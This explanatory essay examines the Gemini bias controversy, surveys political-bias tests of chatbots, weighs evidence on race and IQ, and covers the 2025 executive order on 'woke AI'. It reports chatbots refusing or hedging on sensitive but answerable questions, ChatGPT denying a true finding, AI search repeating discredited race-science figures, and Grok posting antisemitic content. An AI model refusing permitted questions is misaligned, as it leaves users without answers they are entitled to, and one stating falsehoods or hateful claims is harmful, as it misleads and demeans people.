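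Gemini seems to have been wrong to list Senator Tom Cotton for cosponsoring a bill to exclude transgender students from sports, because a bill is not a statement. But it was right to leave out the two Democrats whose violent remarks Fox News mentioned, neither of whom was a senator. A hate speech policy that covers gender identity could also produce a lopsided list without any party preference, because the parties disagree on that issue. A better test would remove names and parties from a large set of senators' statements and have Gemini classify each one several times. Google replied that the app's responses "aren't always perfect" and that surveys rank it among the least biased.

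AI companies run their own tests, but not all with the same goal. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* notes that Anthropic pursues political even-handedness, which it measures with an automated evaluation that anyone can inspect, while OpenAI mainly pursues objectivity. These goals can conflict, since a chatbot that argues both sides of a settled factual question equally well is even-handed but not objective.

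In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six models and had a reporter score the answers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the results:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
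| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite counted Grok as one of the two most balanced models, but 73% of its answers gave only one side, while Gemini presented both. The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second view, so the other models might present both sides more often with more space. Giving both sides is not always better, since some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for the United States conquering new territory.

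Other methods make the models look more alike. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Most of the models, including Gemini, usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

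Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to argue for and against matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One score measured whether the tone and framing were the same for both subjects, and another whether the answers were helpful. They scored these separately because a chatbot that hedges on everything would look fair but be of little use. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% for consistent tone and 72.8% for helpfulness, against 38.0% and 76.3% for GPT-5.5. The Post's test had put these two models at opposite ends. Gemini gives both sides when a user asks what it thinks, but when asked to argue a case, it is hardly more even-handed than GPT-5.5.

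## Does the episode show that AI companies suppress candour about group differences?

Many critics thought that Gemini's pictures and its slanted answers had a common cause. Their case can be laid out as four premises:

1. Google deliberately tuned Gemini to behave as it did.
2. The tuning, and the failure to stop it, came from a company culture that punishes unwelcome observations.
3. The same pressure shapes written answers about average differences between groups, such as the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans.
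4. Those answers withhold what the evidence supports.

The best-known critics argued for the claims about tuning and culture, and for a general version of the claim about written answers. They based their argument on historical pictures and political replies, not on IQ, so the link to IQ extends it. That extension has a ready audience, though. *The Far Right Is Becoming Obsessed With Race and IQ* (Breland, 2024) described how "noticer" had become a coy term on the American right for someone who believes racial inequalities are biological.

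### Whether Google meant it

Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) argued that the behaviour was "deliberately engineered", because an unguided process would be unlikely to learn both what Nazi uniforms look like and that the men wearing them were African. In a post that Stratechery reproduced, Nate Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed".

The most detailed account is *Google's Culture of Fear* by Mike Solana, editor of the news site Pirate Wires, who interviewed Google staff. He reported that one language model rewrote users' requests. It had been trained on examples from a second model, which worked from a pages-long diversity "preamble". An unnamed person close to the system told him the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity.

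Google admitted that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so the intervention was deliberate, but it doesn't follow that anyone wanted the false pictures. Reed Albergotti of Semafor called them technical errors in fine-tuning and thought that nobody at Google had set out to depict the pope as a woman. Against this kind of defence, Silver reasonably argued that a request for Vikings is an ordinary use of an image generator and that the result was predictable. Solana's sources said that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, Google was reckless, which is worse than being surprised but still different from intending to falsify history.

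The evidence of intent is much weaker for written answers, which are the subject of the critics' conclusion. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said of Gemini in March 2024 that the company hadn't "fully understood why it leans left in many cases" (Block and Reingold, 2024, *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*). Brin had an obvious interest in saying so, but training on human ratings can produce a slant that nobody chose.

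### Company culture and the Damore comparison

Quillette's main example of Google's culture was James Damore, an engineer Google fired in 2017 after he circulated a memo about its diversity policies. Damore suggested that average differences between men and women in interests and personality might partly explain why fewer women work in technology. The memo was about sex, not race. Google said he had advanced "harmful gender stereotypes".

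The comparison is relevant because Google punished an employee over a claim about an average group difference, and others presumably took note. But it shows only what one employee risked seven years earlier. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan used the same case to make the opposite point, treating both Damore's memo and the anger at Gemini as episodes in a campaign against diversity policy. Phan thought critics had mistaken a brittle technical fix for a conspiracy. Such a campaign may explain why the story spread so widely, but critics with a political motive could still be right about how Google works.

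Block and Reingold interviewed several former employees who blamed Google's culture. Shaun Maguire, the most prominent, said he "was not shocked at all" by the pictures. He had left Google's investment arm in 2019, more than four years before the launch, and the firm called his account of its hiring "baseless and factually inaccurate". A former Google AI researcher told them that a model reflects the people who trained it. Solana's sources were mostly current staff, and almost all used the phrase "culture of fear". These people had chosen to talk to sympathetic journalists, so their agreement doesn't show how common their view was.

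Solana's own reporting also complicates the argument. He called the ideology "only a symptom" of larger problems, the most important being that "nobody's in charge". TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* likewise argued that culture-war accounts made Google seem more coherent than it was. And if colleagues did warn the Gemini team, as Quillette allowed they might have, then someone spoke up and the company ignored them. Ignoring warnings is a serious problem, but fear of speaking up doesn't fully explain it.

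Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, first attributed the pictures to Google's fear of criticism. After seeing the written answers, he decided that the company had come to feel obliged to tell users what to believe. He called on Google to remove the employees responsible and the managers who had let them "run amok", "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

The episode can also be explained without ideology. Dave Willner pointed to the team's lack of time and resources, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson also blamed haste. Haste explains why Google missed the errors, but not why they went in one direction. Google's wish to avoid one kind of embarrassment more than another explains the direction, and Google was not alone in that wish, since Meta's image generator made similar mistakes. The premise still holds in a weaker form, in that Google's priorities made some errors easier to overlook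 than others.

### From pictures to written answers

Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, connected the pictures to the text most clearly. He noted that Gemini would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family, and that it refused to give a recipe for foie gras but treated cannibalism as a morally grey issue. Such answers made the pictures look like an expression of the system's "underlying worldview". A typical conservative reaction, he wrote, was to assume that the rest of the internet has a subtler bias in the same direction. Franklin (2024), in *The tech overlords want to reshape reality*, predicted that Gemini's biases would return in a less obvious form. This is hard to test, because good behaviour from Gemini would fit the prediction about as well as bad behaviour.

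Producing a false picture of the past is also a different fault from withholding a finding, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Gemini drew women as nineteenth-century senators because a rule added variety where it didn't belong. A chatbot that avoids a question about test scores has added nothing false, and the cause may be a different stage of training.

Some research suggests that fairness training can make models worse at recognising real differences. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with 16,000 questions designed to show whether they recognise when groups should be treated differently. American law, for example, makes men but not women liable for the draft. The paper separated questions of fact from questions of value, and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire on this kind of task.

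Models may contain more knowledge about group differences than their answers show. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), from researchers at Tianjin University, proposes that models default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. The researchers' remedy is to have the model do these in two separate steps. On this account, the models are taking a shortcut, though a company's training could still have made them more likely to take it.

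*The Alignment Veto* (2025) comes closer to measuring suppression. Across 29 sensitive survey questions, models refused to answer 42% of the time on LGBTQ+ topics but were reasonably accurate when they did answer. On gender equality they refused 22% of the time but answered badly. More willingness to answer would therefore help on LGBTQ+ topics but do little on gender equality. Some models also failed to answer before they had completed safety training, so the full training can't explain every failure to answer.

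These studies make the premise plausible for sensitive subjects in general. None of them tested answers about race and IQ.

### What the evidence on race and IQ supports

Whether an answer withholds something depends on what there is to withhold, and "race and IQ" covers three separate questions.

For much of the twentieth century, Black Americans averaged about 15 points (one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread) below white Americans on IQ tests. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In 2006, William Dickens and James Flynn compared the samples used to standardise the tests and found that Black Americans had gained four to seven points on white Americans between 1972 and 2002. Other researchers disputed the size of the gain.

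The real dispute is over the cause of the gap. David Robert Grimes attributed it to environment in a Scientific American opinion article, *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of 'Race Science'*. He pointed out that childhood iodine deficiency alone is associated with a loss of about 12 points, and that scores in Kenya rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998 as nutrition, health and parents' literacy improved. Genes can't change that fast, so environments can produce differences as large as the American gap, though this doesn't by itself prove that they produced all of it.

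The writer Richard Hanania has made the hereditarian case that genes explain part of the gap. He argues that different climates shaped how populations look and must have shaped their minds as well. He also attacks the reply that most genetic variation lies within races, not between them. He is right that this reply doesn't rule out a difference in averages. But his argument shows only that a genetic difference is possible, not which group would score higher or by how much.

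The fact that genes influence differences in IQ between individuals does not help the hereditarian case either. Suppose a farmer sows a handful of mixed seed in rich soil and another from the same bag in poor soil. The differences in height within each plot may be entirely genetic, even though the difference between the plots is entirely due to the soil.

Direct genetic evidence would be more conclusive, but it is hard to get. Researchers can add up the many small genetic effects associated with schooling or test scores, but they have estimated those effects mostly in people of European ancestry. The totals predict poorly in other populations and partly reflect family environment. In a 2021 study that worked around some of these problems, the biologist Kevin Bird found no sign that natural selection had caused differences in the relevant variants between African and European populations.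 In 2023 the US National Academies advised researchers not to use race as a proxy for human genetic variation.

Surveys of experts are more mixed. Hanania cites a 1987 survey, which predates modern genetics, in which 45% said that genes and environment both contributed to the gap, 15% said environment alone and 1% said genes alone. The other 39% gave none of these answers. In a survey that Heiner Rindermann and colleagues published in 2020, respondents on average attributed about half the gap to genes. At most 102 people answered, and their views on this question were strongly correlated with their politics. A candid account should mention these surveys, but they record opinions and can't replace the missing genetic evidence.

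A difference between group averages is very weak evidence about any individual. If two groups' averages were 10 points apart and both had the usual spread, about a quarter of the lower-scoring group would score above the other group's average. Someone picked at random from the lower-scoring group would outscore someone picked at random from the other about 32% of the time. An employer or teacher who can look at a person's own work would learn almost nothing more from the averages.

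A candid answer would therefore state that the gap exists and has narrowed, that environmental causes are well established, and that no direct evidence shows a genetic cause, though a minority of researchers argue for one. It would add that nobody can infer from this how clever a particular person is. A chatbot would be withholding a finding if it denied the gap, but not if it declined to call the gap genetic.

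### How chatbots answer

No published study appears to have systematically asked current chatbots about race and IQ, but an older example shows that the worry has some basis. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), a paper about a medical language model, printed several models' replies to a question about differences in brain size between Black and white people. Meta's Llama 2 declined to make the comparison. ChatGPT-3.5 went further and replied that science had debunked the idea that brain size is directly related to intelligence.

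That is misleading. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2015 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain size and test scores, so brain size accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in scores. The relationship is real, but it is weak and does not explain racial gaps. ChatGPT apparently denied a true statement because it was similar to an offensive one. This was a single reply from a model that is now long out of date.

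The closest systematic test, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026), concerns a different claim. It asked more than 25 versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate a statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100. The statement was based on an argument by the writer Frank Salter, who starts from accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and concludes that ethnic groups have "genetic interests" that migration erodes. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects that conclusion. All the models correctly rated two other statements about evolution, one plainly true and one plainly false.

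In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast rated Salter's claim 74.8 on average through the developer interface. Gemini 3 Pro rated it 15 every time, although the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated it 45. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro still rated the claim 15 through the developer interface, but its ratings on the website ranged from 15 to 60 and averaged 35.7. A company with a settled policy on such claims would presumably want more consistent answers.

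Two models sometimes refused to give a rating: Claude Opus 4.1 in all 15 attempts on the web, and GPT-5.1 Chat in 6 of 20 through the developer interface. Scarso and colleagues call refusal the most defensible response, since a number puts the claim on the same scale as established science. That objection to giving a number is fair, but a user who asks about Salter's claim learns more from a reply that separates the sound biology from the unsupported conclusion. A bare refusal can also make users suspect that the chatbot is hiding something.

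A test of political facts gives the critics some support on other subjects. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes how the research group Just Facts gave four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on the left or the right. Gemini got 91% right when the falsehood was popular on the right and 76% when it was popular on the left. The percentages imply that it missed three of 33 questions in the first set and 16 of 67 in the second. Only ChatGPT's difference, 94% against 75%, was statistically significant, and Grok's ran the other way. The test also couldn't measure reticence, because multiple-choice questions leave no room to hedge.

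### When AI repeats race science

In 2024 AI search tools made the opposite error. Patrik Hermansson, a researcher with the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating a network that promotes race science when he looked up national IQs on Google. AI Overviews, which puts a written answer above the search results, gave him 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone. The two decimal places made the last figure look carefully measured, but it would put nearly everyone in Sierra Leone below about 70, which doctors generally treat as one sign of intellectual disability.

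The numbers came from Richard Lynn, a psychologist who spent two decades as president of the Pioneer Fund, which financed race science. WIRED's *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results* (2024) confirmed Hermansson's findings and found that Microsoft's Copilot and the search engine Perplexity also used Lynn's work. Rebecca Sear, who directs a centre for culture and evolution at Brunel University London, told the magazine that unquestioning use of these figures was "deeply problematic".

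Google replied that for some searches "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". Mind Matters thought this could well be the explanation, since a system that must produce an answer will use whatever source has one. If so, nobody at Google chose to promote Lynn, and the images of Black Nazis were also unintended.

The episode also undermines an assumption behind the critics' argument. Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* suggested that a model without such tuning would give people "what essentially amounts to the truth", based on what most people have written. But the writing on a subject can be scarce and wrong. One tool repeated what it found about national IQs without checking it, and so gave users a discredited number as fact.

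Telling a model to be bolder can also fail. In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok then published antisemitic posts that invoked Hitler, as PolitiFact recounts. xAI later advertised Grok 4.20 to Fox News as "the only non-woke AI in existence". A commitment to evidence would improve an answer about IQ, but permission to offend would not.

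### The argument in politics

Politicians took up the complaint quickly. Senator Lummis's office and the Montana Department of Justice sent Google letters about Gemini, and Lummis's letter cited Silver's posts. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Alphabet for its communications with the Biden administration about moderating content. A week later he asked 16 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI, whether the administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Jordan suspected government pressure, whereas Quillette blamed the beliefs of Google's staff. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* had already tried to combine the two explanations by claiming that a Google paper on Gemini 1.5 showed a direct connection with President Biden's executive order on AI.

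President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. Without naming Google, it says that "one major AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures", including the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also cites a refusal to celebrate the achievements of white people and the answer about misgendering and nuclear apocalypse. The order explicitly condemns the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", a charge most of Gemini's critics had left implicit, but none of its three examples is a suppressed finding about a group difference.

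The order requires language models bought by federal agencies to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

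Read literally, the truth-seeking principle would rule out both a chatbot that denied the gap in test scores and one that stated as fact that the gap is genetic. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma but gives no example from the right. A supplier could reasonably conclude that a slant to the left is riskier than a slant to the right. Critics blamed the same sort of lopsided incentive for Gemini's behaviour.

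The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts must require compliance with both principles, and suppliers must provide documentation of the model and its acceptable uses, along with a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance relies on disclosure rather than a list of approved answers, which is sensible because replies can vary widely between a website and a developer interface. Political pressure had changed little by the time Brookings tested seven chatbots, and only Grok had shifted noticeably with Washington politics.
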